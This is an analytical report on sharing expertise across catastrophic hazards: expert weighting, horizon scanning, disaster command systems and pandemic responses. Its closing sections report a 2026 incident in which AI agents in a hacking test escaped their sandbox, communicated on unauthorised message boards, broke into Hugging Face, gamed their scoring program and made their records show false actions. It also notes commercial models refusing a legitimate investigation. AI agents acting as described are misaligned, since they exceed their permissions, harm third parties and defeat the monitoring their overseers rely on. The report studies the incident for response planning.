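Neglecting these difficulties could distort an event tree badly. Suppose that a biological weapon takes five steps. An analyst who has read the published methods gives each a 90% chance of success, while someone who has watched capable teams struggle gives each 50%. Their estimates for the whole project are

0.9⁵ ≈ 59% and 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

Both of them used the same method correctly, and their answers differ by a factor of about 19.

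This argument has limits. A reviewer for H-Diplo | ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security, notes that detailed information on most bioweapons programmes is scarce, so academic case studies mostly cover past efforts. Analysts who rely on them may underrate a future group with better tools. People with laboratory experience can also misjudge how hard the work is, as the specialists surveyed for Hong and colleagues' trial did.

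The two scholars' arguments suggest hiring different kinds of analyst. Judging whether a culture will grow takes someone who has grown cultures. But understanding how fear, secrecy or bad management slows a weapons programme is partly a general skill, so an analyst who has studied these problems in covert nuclear programmes could reasonably look for them in biological ones. A joint body could share this second kind of analyst more easily than the first.

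### Scoring the experts

When specialists disagree, as they did over the tubes, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each of them. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way to do this without judging their arguments. Analysts have applied his method to subjects as different as nuclear accidents and volcanoes.

Before asking about the real problem, the analyst gives every expert test questions. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure with a 5% chance of being too high, and a high figure with a 5% chance of being too low. Over many questions, about 90% of the true answers should fall between a good expert's low and high figures.

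The expert then gets two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss the expected pattern by at least this much. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since somebody who says that a reactor accident would kill between zero and a billion people is safe but useless. Each expert's weight is

weight = calibration score × information score

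The analyst can set the weight to zero if calibration falls below a chosen minimum.

Suppose Anna and Ben answer ten test questions. Anna's ranges contain eight of the correct answers and Ben's contain six, with the answers spread evenly above and below their middle estimates. Cooke's formula gives Anna a calibration score of about 0.83 and Ben one of about 0.10. Even if Ben's ranges are narrow enough to give him twice Anna's information score, his overconfidence leaves him with only about 20% of the combined weight.

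This method is fully general because the same arithmetic works for any hazard. It also gives no weight to job titles or skill in meetings. That would have helped in 2002, when test questions about the wall thickness of foreign rockets might have exposed the gap in the Army analysts' knowledge before the CIA relied on their opinion.

But someone who knows the subject has to write the questions. A test about American rockets might have given the Army's analysts an excellent score and made matters worse. Ten questions is also a small sample. Ben's score of 0.10 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly about one time in ten, so he may have been unlucky.

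Good test questions about the worst catastrophes are even harder to find. An engineer can answer questions about how pumps perform in tests and then estimate how they would perform in an accident. It isn't clear what known quantities could be used to test who is good at estimating the chance of nuclear war or an AI takeover. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk. Weighting also can't help much if all the experts share the same false belief, as most of the agencies did about Iraq.

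### One team for six hazards

The US government has also asked a single team to assess very different catastrophes. A 2022 law required a global catastrophic risk assessment, and DHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency turned to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a research centre run by RAND. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

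The team asked much the same questions about each hazard: how likely it is, what it could do, what causes it, how uncertain the evidence is, and whether the risk will change over the next decade. This shows that one organisation can put six hazards into a common format. It is weaker evidence that the same analysts can assess them all, because the assessment has 19 named contributors, including Daniel Gerstein, who had written a book on bioterrorism, and Edward Geist, who had written one on civil defence against nuclear war. The team was also summarising existing research, which takes less specialist knowledge than producing it.

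The RAND team used a common format for the hazards but did not put them all on a common scale. According to RAND's summary, it estimated likelihood and consequences only "where feasible". Geologists can count the traces of past eruptions and asteroid impacts, but AI has no such record, and two world wars and a few Cold War crises give little basis for calculating the odds of a nuclear war. The harms are also hard to compare, because an asteroid could do most of its damage within days, while climate change does its over decades.

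The team could compare the direction of the risks more easily than their size. RAND reported in a newsletter that global catastrophic risk as a whole had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade, though not because of supervolcanoes, asteroids or comets. Analysts can reach such a conclusion without knowing the absolute level of any risk. For example, they can say that the danger of nuclear war has grown if an arms treaty lapses and rival powers build more warheads. An official dividing a budget between pandemics and nuclear war also needs to know how large each risk is and how much the money would reduce it.

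## Does a mixed group of experts spot new dangers better than specialists do?

The six hazards in the RAND assessment were familiar long before the team started. Horizon scanning is meant to find unfamiliar dangers, and advocates of a joint body hope that people from several fields would find more of them together than separately. Mixed panels seem good at spreading news from one field to another. There is much less evidence that they spot new dangers before specialists do, and most existing panels meet only briefly before their members return to their jobs.

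### How a scan works

The conservation biologist William Sutherland and his colleagues have scanned every year since 2009 for emerging issues in conservation. Their method resembles the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous judgements, hear each other's reasons, then judge again. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) used this method to look for developments that could greatly affect society. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with a larger and more international group.

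| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, from the UK and US | 38, from six continents |
| Issues on the long list | 70 | 83 |
| Issues left after anonymous scoring | 34 | 41 |
| Issues left after discussion and rescoring | 20 | 20 |

Each participant submits two to five issues. The organisers ask for a moderate level of detail, because "regulation of bioengineering" would be too broad to act on and a single conference would be too narrow to matter. Participants then privately give each issue a single score out of 1,000 for how plausible, new and important they think it is.

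Some people score more generously than others, so the organisers convert each score:

z = (score − that person's average score) / standard deviation of that person's scores

If one participant's scores average 600 with a standard deviation of 100, and another's average 300 with a standard deviation of 200, a 700 from the first and a 500 from the second both convert to 1. The organisers average the converted scores and keep roughly the top half of the list.

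Before the workshop, two or three people research each remaining issue. In the 2017 scan they were generally not experts in the topic. In the 2020 scan they were called "cynics", and the person who had proposed an issue could not speak until at least three others had. After about ten minutes of discussion, everyone scored the issue again in private. An outsider can check whether the published evidence supports a claim, and specialists in the room can correct the outsider's mistakes.

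### How much do the scores mean?

Discussion changed the 2020 list a great deal. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues took this as a sign that deliberation had worked.

A less flattering explanation is that the scores may have been mostly noise. Nine of the final 20 issues had been in the first-round top 20, and picking 20 at random from the shortlist of 41 would include about 9.8 of them on average. Among the shortlisted issues, a high first-round score therefore did not help predict which ones would survive. The participants may instead have learned a lot in ten minutes. The two rounds also did not have exactly the same voters, because 13 of the 38 participants missed the workshop.

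The 2017 scan offers some evidence of noise. Wintle and colleagues measured how far participants' first-round rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was 0.15, and the rankings of a typical pair of participants had a correlation of 0.11. Wintle and colleagues called this agreement substantial, and it is too high to be chance, but it seems weak.

Averaging many people's scores makes up for some of this. If *r* is the typical correlation between two people, the average rankings of two separate panels of *n* people should have a correlation of about

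nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With *r* at 0.11, the correlation between two panels would be 0.38 if each had five people and 0.71 if each had 20. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and assume that both panels are drawn from the same pool. But they suggest that a joint body would get a more consistent list from 20 people working for a day than from five permanent scanners.

### What does the mixture add?

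The 2020 list differed substantially from the 2017 one. Half of the participants were new, and the group included people from more countries and a higher proportion of social scientists. Kemp and colleagues thought these changes in the group were probably part of the reason, but they had also widened the definition of bioengineering, and research had moved on. Neither scan ran a panel of narrow specialists alongside the mixed one, so the scans can't show which kind of group spots new dangers better. Groups of specialists do run similar scans. *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation* reports one by 18 experts on European pollinators, but its subject is too different from gene editing for a useful comparison with the mixed panels.

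A panel's mix of expertise may also affect its list of dangers less than one would expect. The participants in the 2017 scan worked more on food, farming and the environment than on medicine, yet their final list leaned towards medicine. Wintle and colleagues suggest that this reflects the importance society places on health and the money invested in it. If so, adding a few nuclear engineers to a panel wouldn't necessarily put more nuclear dangers on its list.

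The clearest benefit is that people in one field learn what people in another already know. Very few conservation practitioners had heard of synthetic biology in 2012, according to Wintle and colleagues. Scientists from the two fields met in 2013, and that year's conservation scan drew conservationists' attention to gene editing, which geneticists already knew about, as a tool against invasive species and disease-carrying animals. Research on both uses then advanced quickly.

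*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines horizon scanning as a search for threats and opportunities "not well recognized within a particular field". In the 2020 bioengineering scan, an average of about 70% of participants had already heard of each issue, so the panel was mostly choosing among issues that many members already knew. Such a list could be very useful to an official who knew none of the issues, but it is not evidence that mixed panels notice dangers before specialists do.

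Kemp and colleagues also secretly told two participants to propose more speculative and transformative issues, and four of their nine proposals reached the final list of 20. If the 20 had been drawn at random from the 83 issues, at least four of any given nine would have been chosen about 14% of the time, so the result is encouraging but could easily be luck. In the devil's advocate experiments described earlier, assigned dissent worked less well than sincere dissent, but proposing an unlikely idea on instruction may be easier than arguing against a view one actually holds. Asking participants for unlikely ideas also doesn't require anyone who works on another hazard.

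Even a very broad group of experts can miss something large. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) tried to identify which of 302 hazards, listed by the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, could grow into a global catastrophe. It surveyed experts on eight types of hazard, used 254 of the responses, and picked out ten hazards. It noted that the original list didn't seem to include any hazards related to AI, which it had to discuss separately. Experts who start from a fixed list are unlikely to find what it leaves out, however varied they are. The bioengineering scans avoided this by letting participants propose their own issues.

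### Do the predictions come true?

The issues on these lists are usually too vague to score like forecasting tournament questions, so reviewers have to judge whether each one became important. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) did this for the 15 issues in the first conservation scan. They traced each issue through the scientific literature and the news media, and checked whether 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of it or involved in it.

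They judged that five of the scan's 15 issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. If moderate effects count as a success, the scan was right about 11 issues, or 73%.

This is a respectable result, but *Ten Years On* is the scanners' review of their own scan. The result also has no obvious baseline. Many environmental issues that seemed plausible in 2009 would probably have had at least moderate effects by 2019, and one well-read conservationist's list might have done nearly as well.

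The 73% figure also covers only the issues that made the list. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 new issues had at least moderate effects on conservation during the decade. The scan would then have identified 11 of the 40, or 28%. A body responsible for preparing for catastrophes should care more about the 28% than the 73%, because a missed pandemic could kill millions, while a false alarm wastes some time. Reviews of scans rarely count the misses, partly because nobody has a complete list of what the scanners could have found.

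Kemp and colleagues published the anonymous scores for their whole long list, so someone could check in 2030 whether the 60 or so discarded issues turned out to matter less than the 20 they kept. That would test the panel's choices, but it wouldn't reveal dangers that nobody proposed. *Trouble on the horizon*, on invasive species, recommends that horizon scanners also estimate when each issue will emerge, which would make later reviews easier.

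One such estimate has already proved wrong. The 2017 scan listed adaptable "platform" technologies for fighting new pandemics among the issues that would become most relevant more than ten years later. By 2020, many of the Covid-19 vaccines in testing used platforms developed for other diseases. The panel chose an important subject, but a government that relied on its estimate of the timing would have prepared too late.

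The criteria of these scans don't suit catastrophic hazards very well either. Wintle and colleagues left out the extreme risks posed by small malicious groups because bioengineers already knew about them. They also left out issues they considered too improbable or too distant, though they acknowledged that such issues can be good subjects for a scan. A joint body could use their procedure but would need to change the scoring criteria.

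### A question from outside the field

The Spiez Convergence conferences in Switzerland are a better example of people from different fields finding a danger together. Spiez Laboratory is the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Switzerland started the conferences in 2014 to monitor how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The organisers are especially interested in work where the two sciences overlap.

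The organizers of the 2021 meeting invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to search for new drugs, to speak about how such technology could be misused. The company's scientists had spent years using computers to design helpful molecules and had not thought seriously about designing harmful ones. To prepare the talk, they tested whether one of their own models could design toxic compounds, and found that it could. They did not make any of the compounds. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the company published a warning, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), with an arms-control researcher and a scientist from Spiez.

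The arms-control specialists contributed the question of whether someone could misuse the company's model. They didn't need to know how the model worked to ask it, and they could probably have asked the same question of a company that designs proteins or pesticides. Their question was much like the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, which helped people use something they already knew.

The rest required chemists who knew the model. They had to choose a meaningful test, recognise which results resembled known weapons, and judge how far to trust predictions about compounds that nobody had made. Someone without that training might have dismissed a real danger or mistaken a list of impossible molecules for new weapons. A prediction that a compound is toxic doesn't show that anyone could produce it or use it as a weapon.

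This is only one case, and people remember it because the invitation led to something. Other invitations may have produced nothing useful. Still, it comes closer than the bioengineering lists to showing that a mixed group can find a danger its members had missed separately. The two sides didn't have to work for the same organisation to do so.

### A current scan of AI and biology

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, publishes a scan every six months on the combination of AI and the life sciences. Each edition draws on published research and on roughly 10 to 20 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*. NTI invites some new experts and some earlier participants each time. A working group then comments on the draft.

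The first edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), drew on interviews and other discussions with 21 experts. It describes what current systems can do and predicts developments over the next 6 to 18 months and two to five years ahead. For example, it predicts that AI will become better integrated with biological design tools and automated laboratories within 18 months. It also lists disagreements among the experts. Some thought that AI models trained on DNA sequences were revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. They also disagreed about whether progress depended more on better data or better algorithms.

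Reporting these disputes is an advantage over the bioengineering scans, whose average scores can hide disagreement. But NTI does not describe any anonymous scoring, so readers can't tell how many experts held each view, and one author has more influence over what is included.

The spring edition, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), judged that events were continuing "largely as expected", although this was NTI's own verdict after only a few months. Such scans can date quickly. This one covered developments up to the beginning of April, and Teran then had to add several AI models released later that month. The most striking ability of one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was finding flaws in software, which the winter predictions had not covered. Teran warned that such abilities could endanger high-security laboratories or allow someone to corrupt biological databases.

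NTI's panel covered AI and biology, and computer security turned out to matter too. An advocate of a joint body could fairly point to this gap, but NTI could fill it by inviting a few computer security experts to the next round.

### Who needs to be permanent?

Twenty-five people travelled to Cambridge in October 2019 for the 2020 scan's workshop. They discussed 41 issues in one day, at about ten minutes each, for a total of just under seven hours. Even including the time they had spent submitting, scoring and researching issues, this was a small commitment compared with a full-time job. Pew's *New conservation opportunities and obstacles in a new year* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the latest conservation scan, the seventeenth, in which 26 scientists and practitioners reduced nearly 100 issues to 15.

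Temporary participants may even be better than permanent staff at spotting new dangers. They hear about new work because they are still doing research, and many ask their colleagues for suggestions. A virologist who left the laboratory for a permanent scanning office would gradually lose that advantage.

Someone has to choose the participants, run the scoring, keep the old lists, check later what came true, and take warnings to a government that can act on them. A small secretariat could do most of this for every hazard if it had a good facilitator and enough contacts in each field to know whom to invite. Secret intelligence is harder to handle this way because most visiting academics have no clearance to see it. For scanners to use it, a joint body would need to vet outside specialists in advance or rely on permanent staff for that part of the search.

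## Does skill in managing one kind of disaster carry over to another?

Horizon scanners can meet for a day and then disband, but incident response needs people who can start work within hours and already know how to work together. A joint body would therefore probably have to employ some responders permanently. How many of them it could share across different kinds of disaster depends on how much of the work is the same for each.

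### Two kinds of demand

Sociologists at Ohio State University's Disaster Research Center studied more than 100 disasters over seven years. Drawing on that work, Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972), in *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, divided the tasks a community faces in a disaster into two kinds. One kind, agent-generated demands, comes from the hazard itself, which they called the disaster agent. They listed eight such demands, including warning people, rescuing them, treating the injured and restoring services such as electricity.

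Response-generated demands come from the effort to deal with the disaster. The five demands are communicating, keeping track of the situation, mobilising people and equipment, coordinating organisations, and settling who has authority. A community that sends 40 crews into a flooded town has to tell them where to go and keep them out of each other's way, and it would have to do much the same after an earthquake.

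The table applies this scheme to a flood and to two emergencies outside their main subject.

| Demand | Flood | Epidemic | Radiation leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (hazard) | Measure rain and river levels | Notice that unusual illnesses share a cause | Detect radiation and predict its path |
| Protection (hazard) | Stack sandbags, evacuate | Isolate patients, trace contacts | Keep people indoors or evacuate them |
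| Medical care (hazard) | Treat injuries | Treat patients without spreading the infection | Decontaminate people, treat radiation sickness |
| Keeping track (response) | Find out which roads are open | Find out where cases are rising | Find out which areas are contaminated |
| Coordination (response) | Assign boats and crews | Assign nurses and tests | Assign monitoring teams |

This supports the all-hazards approach, because planners can prepare for the response-generated demands once and use the preparation many times. Dynes and colleagues expected their findings to apply to other emergencies to the extent that these share elements with natural disasters. But some response-generated demands also require knowledge of the specific hazard. For example, someone tracking an epidemic has to know that a fall in reported cases may only mean that laboratories have run out of tests.

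Their evidence also comes from much smaller events than those a joint body would manage. They advised planners to prepare for likely disasters and not to dwell on horrors such as 10,000 casualties in one community. This was sensible advice for a town council, since major disasters were then killing about 200 people a year across the United States. They described nuclear catastrophe as hypothetical and improbable for most citizens, and noted that emergencies involving conflict, such as riots, differ in important ways from natural disasters.

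Researchers found that panic was rare in disasters, but officials often delayed warnings because they expected it. The usual difficulty was getting people to move at all. In 1961, more than half a million people left the coasts of Texas and Louisiana before Hurricane Carla, yet most residents stayed in their own areas despite an intensive warning campaign. After a tornado hit the Flint-Beecher area in 1953, local people took between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 927 casualties to hospital within about four hours, with almost no help from formal organisations.

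A disaster manager who had learned to rely on neighbours to rescue people from rubble would have to be careful in an epidemic. Neighbours who crowd around a patient with Ebola may catch it and take it home.

The advice that an appropriate response matters more than a fast one may not carry over to epidemics. Dynes and colleagues thought it far more important to get valid information than to act immediately. But if an outbreak has 100 cases and doubles every three days, it will reach 1,600 cases while officials wait 12 days for better data. A manager with experience only of floods might not realise how much harm such a delay can do.

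### A command system from California wildfires

Firefighters made the most influential attempt to standardise how agencies organise a disaster response. In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in southern California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. Many agencies sent crews, but they used different names for the same equipment, could not always reach each other by radio and had no agreed way to decide who was in charge. A federally funded partnership of fire agencies called FIRESCOPE then designed the Incident Command System (ICS) to solve these problems.

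In the Incident Command System (ICS), one commander, or a small group from the agencies involved, sets the objectives. Sections for operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration report to the commander. Each supervisor directs roughly three to seven people, and everyone uses the same job titles. If each supervisor directs five, a commander can reach 125 people through two layers of supervisors (5 × 5 × 5). A small incident may need only a commander and one crew, and the commander can add the rest of the structure if the incident grows.

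Nothing in this structure is specific to fire. The people who know about fire mostly work in operations and planning, and in principle an agency could replace them with virologists and keep everything else. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government applied that idea to every hazard. A presidential directive in February 2003 ordered a single national system for managing incidents, the Department of Homeland Security built it around ICS, and the government later made adoption a condition of preparedness grants.

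Research on how well ICS works outside fires is thinner than this history suggests. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), Buck, Trainor and Aguirre examined how urban search-and-rescue teams used ICS in nine disasters. They found that it worked best when the people using it already belonged to a community, the tasks were routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements appeared. Jensen and Waugh reviewed the wider literature in 2014 and concluded that researchers still knew too little to say when the system works.

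A joint body would struggle to meet those conditions. Firefighters use ICS every summer with people they know, whereas a global catastrophe would bring together organisations that had never met, to do work that none of them does routinely. Regular exercises could build some of that familiarity, though Dynes and colleagues warned that communities resist exercises even more than they resist planning.

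Command systems in general have also drawn older criticism. *Preparedness Planning* (Dynes, 1995) counted the military model among several inadequate ways to plan for emergencies, and in 1972 Dynes and his colleagues had complained that former soldiers brought an excessive concern with "control" into civilian planning. They observed that people in a disaster also accept authority from those with technical competence or good information. ICS can accommodate this, since a commander can defer to whoever understands the hazard. Problems arise when an agency chooses commanders for their knowledge of ICS and expects the specialists to follow them.

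The response to an animal epidemic is a more encouraging example. In 2002 and 2003, a task force in California used ICS to eradicate exotic Newcastle disease, a deadly virus of poultry. US Forest Service teams who knew the system from wildfires helped run the task force, while animal-health officials dealt with the disease. The firefighters' skill in organising was useful even though they had no veterinary training.

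### Disaster managers in an epidemic

Covid-19 strained this division of labour much more. On 19 March 2020, FEMA took over from the health department as leader of the US government's operational response. FEMA had long experience of moving supplies and supporting state governments, but it had never led the response to a national pandemic.

Some of the experience carried over. FEMA could set up a national coordination centre, fly in medical supplies and send money to the states through channels it already used for hurricanes. In its initial assessment, published in January 2021, FEMA also described having to adapt procedures designed for more local disasters, and called for a clearer division of responsibilities with the health department. The assessment may be lenient because FEMA was reviewing its own work, but these admissions are significant.

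FEMA's practice of moving staff between regions depends on some regions being unaffected, but by April 2020 every state had a major disaster declaration for COVID-19. The pandemic showed the weakness of pooling responders more clearly than the hurricanes of 2024 did.

The shortage of medical equipment also exposed a gap in knowledge. FEMA had to help decide which states should get ventilators and protective equipment when there weren't enough for everyone. In 2021, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the system FEMA used to process requests held unreliable data on both kinds of equipment. Better record-keeping, which is a general skill, would have helped with that. But even perfect records of past requests would not show which hospitals would run short the following week. Estimating that takes someone who understands how the disease spreads and how long patients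 stay on a ventilator.

The United Nations had tried something similar during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people. In September 2014 it created the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, its first mission for a public health emergency. The mission was meant to add the UN's political influence and logistics to the medical knowledge of the World Health Organization (WHO), whose own response had been slow. It was based in Ghana, outside the three worst-affected countries, and closed in July 2015.

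An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, reported on WHO's response that month. It thought the mission had raised the epidemic's political profile and helped mobilise resources, but had mixed success in coordinating other organisations. The panel preferred to rebuild WHO's emergency capacity rather than rely on a new mission in each emergency. A second panel, set up by the UN Secretary-General, also wanted WHO to lead on health crises, with support from the wider UN system.

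It is hard to say how much difference the mission made, because cases in Liberia were already falling while it was still setting up. A permanent body would at least not have had to build a headquarters in the middle of an epidemic. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a response organisation ready, although a permanent WHO emergency team would serve as well as a joint body.

Responding to the epidemic also required knowledge that logisticians and virologists did not necessarily have. People caught Ebola by caring for sick relatives and washing the bodies of the dead, so responders had to persuade families to change some of their most important customs. The Stocking panel criticised bleak public messages that stressed the lack of a treatment and made communities less willing to cooperate. Local leaders, anthropologists and others who knew the communities would have given better advice.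 A joint body could keep a list of such people, but it could not employ a specialist in every place where an epidemic might begin.

### What the British inquiry recommended

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had concentrated on influenza, as critics had noted in 2021, and had thought too little about how to stop a disease from spreading rather than how to cope with the deaths.

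The Inquiry proposed an independent statutory body for what it called whole-system civil emergencies, those serious enough to involve many parts of government and society. The body would advise governments, examine their plans and recommend improvements. The Inquiry also wanted the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, to lead on such emergencies instead of a single department leading on each.

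This is probably the best official support for sharing expertise across hazards, but it covers only part of the work. A body that checks whether the health department has a credible plan needs good auditors and some specialist advisers. It does not need its own on-call epidemiologists, because the departments and health services would still carry out the response.

The Inquiry also recommended red teams from outside government and the civil service, to guard against groupthink. A generalist on such a team could easily have asked what would happen if the next pandemic wasn't influenza, but officials had already asked this in 2016, when they held Exercise Alice. The exercise imagined an outbreak of the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), and drew attention to contact tracing and quarantine. In 2020 the country still lacked the capacity to do either on a large scale.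 Outside critics might have pressed harder for action, but they could not have supplied the laboratories and tracing staff.

The government replied in January 2025. It supported outside challenge and announced a national pandemic exercise, but did not commit to creating the independent body.

### Does general preparedness help with particular hazards?

WHO collects scores that might seem to show whether skill in managing one kind of disaster carries over to another. Every year, countries rate themselves from 0 to 100 on the capacities they need to meet the International Health Regulations, the treaty on preventing the international spread of disease. These include managing health emergencies in general, chemical events and radiation emergencies. The global averages for chemical events and radiation emergencies have tended to be among the lowest.

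A gap of this kind shows that countries can build a general emergency system without becoming equally ready for every hazard, though the general system may still help with chemical events. In the invented scores below, two different situations produce the same average gap.

| Country | General emergency management | Chemical events, if general skill helps | Chemical events, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
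| A | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 50 |

The gap between the scores is 20 points in both cases, but in the first, countries with better general management are also better prepared for chemical events, while in the second the two are unrelated. The relationship between the scores therefore matters more than the gap. Even a strong relationship could arise because rich countries can afford both, and the scores are limited by the fact that countries assess themselves. A country without a nuclear power station may also have reasonably decided to spend little on preparing for radiation emergencies.

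*Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini et al., 2012) compares outside assessors' evaluations of how well Israeli acute-care hospitals had prepared for mass casualties, chemical events and biological events. Hospitals that had prepared well for one tended to have prepared well for the others. Written procedures, training and drills were more closely linked to overall readiness than equipment or staff knowledge were.

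This is the best evidence here for the all-hazards approach, but it has two weaknesses. A well-managed hospital may simply do everything better, in which case drilling for mass casualties wouldn't improve its response to a chemical leak. The assessors also scored preparation, not performance in a real emergency.

Peleg, Bodas and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view in *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning*. They argue that a growing body of research has found many flaws in the all-hazards approach, and that the pandemic adds to the case against it. Members of the same group have proposed a "top-hazards" approach, in which planners concentrate on the hazards that most threaten their own area. This lets a hospital stock the right drugs and practise the right procedures, whereas an all-hazards plan may leave it with only a telephone list and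 a command chart.

Britain's experience is a problem for advocates of both general and top-hazards planning. Its general emergency system did not provide enough tests or contact tracers for Covid-19. Officials had also made detailed plans for pandemic influenza, which they considered one of the country's gravest risks, but Covid-19 came from a different virus. Perhaps it is better to plan for a class of hazards, such as infectious diseases. Testing, tracing and isolation work against many infections, so a country that developed these capacities for MERS could have used them against Covid-19, though not against a radiation leak.

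### The break-in at Hugging Face

No AI incident has yet come close to a global catastrophe, but one in July 2026 shows in unusual detail who is needed when AI systems get out of control. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which take actions on a computer with little supervision. Some escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

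On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risks, published a joint one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

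Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected it through monitoring that uses AI to sort real threats from daily noise. Staff closed the weaknesses that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. When they disclosed the break-in on 16 July, they could tell that AI agents had carried it out but did not know which model the agents used.

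The defenders contained an attack by AI agents without knowing whose agents they were or why they had attacked. This is good evidence that ordinary security skill transfers to at least some AI incidents. A stolen password works the same way whoever steals it, so the defender's first job is still to disable it.

The speed and volume of the attack did change the work. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, and used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator studying an attack from someone planning one, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. A security team could prepare for this problem by choosing a suitable model in advance, without becoming expert in how AI agents behave.

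OpenAI had more warning and took longer to understand what was happening. The main events, according to OpenAI, were these:

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
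| 5 July | After a server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems |
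| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in |

In early July, responders followed ordinary good practice by removing a shared password, blocking the weak points they had found and reporting the flaw to the software's developer. But the incident-response leaders did not realise at the time what it meant that the agents were communicating with each other. A specialist in AI agents might have asked whether the agents would find another way to communicate.

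The repairs also could not change the model. While earlier agents were using the old board, OpenAI was training the agents that later set up the new one. Those agents may have learned to look for such a channel, in which case rebuilding the server would have removed the board without changing their behavior. This problem has no close equivalent in an ordinary break-in, because the defenders don't train the intruder.

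Lack of AI knowledge was probably only part of the problem. At least one team had seen the message board in May, so the company had some of the necessary information well before its leaders understood it. Dynes and colleagues would have recognised this as a failure of communication, one of the demands that any response creates. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

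On 20 July, linking the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face took no special knowledge of AI. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. The companies then found other traces in common.

Containing the agents took a mixture of skills. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It also had to find and shut down the models themselves. By 23 July it believed it had stopped all work involving the family of models most responsible, but on 29 July it had to shut down another version. It had also stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it on 25 July. Deciding which models count as derived, and so might behave the same way, requires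 people who know how the company built them.

### Who could explain it?

The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check what the agents had done on the networks. AI researchers did most of the work of explaining why the agents had done it. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, where they examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for ways to fool the program scoring them and shared what they found. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how that scoring program worked, and less at stealing answers. An investigator who saw only the theft of credentials and private data might reasonably have suspected spies or criminals and looked for a buyer.

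The evidence was also unusual. Some agents had experimented with making their records show one action while they carried out another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained signs of this. The investigators found only small tests, but they could not rule out having missed other cases. Security investigators are used to intruders who tamper with logs, but here they would also have had to judge how far to trust an AI system's written reasoning, which is itself a research question.

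Even the specialists first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. If three experts on AI agents had this much difficulty, a generalist on the same visits would probably have contributed little to the explanation.

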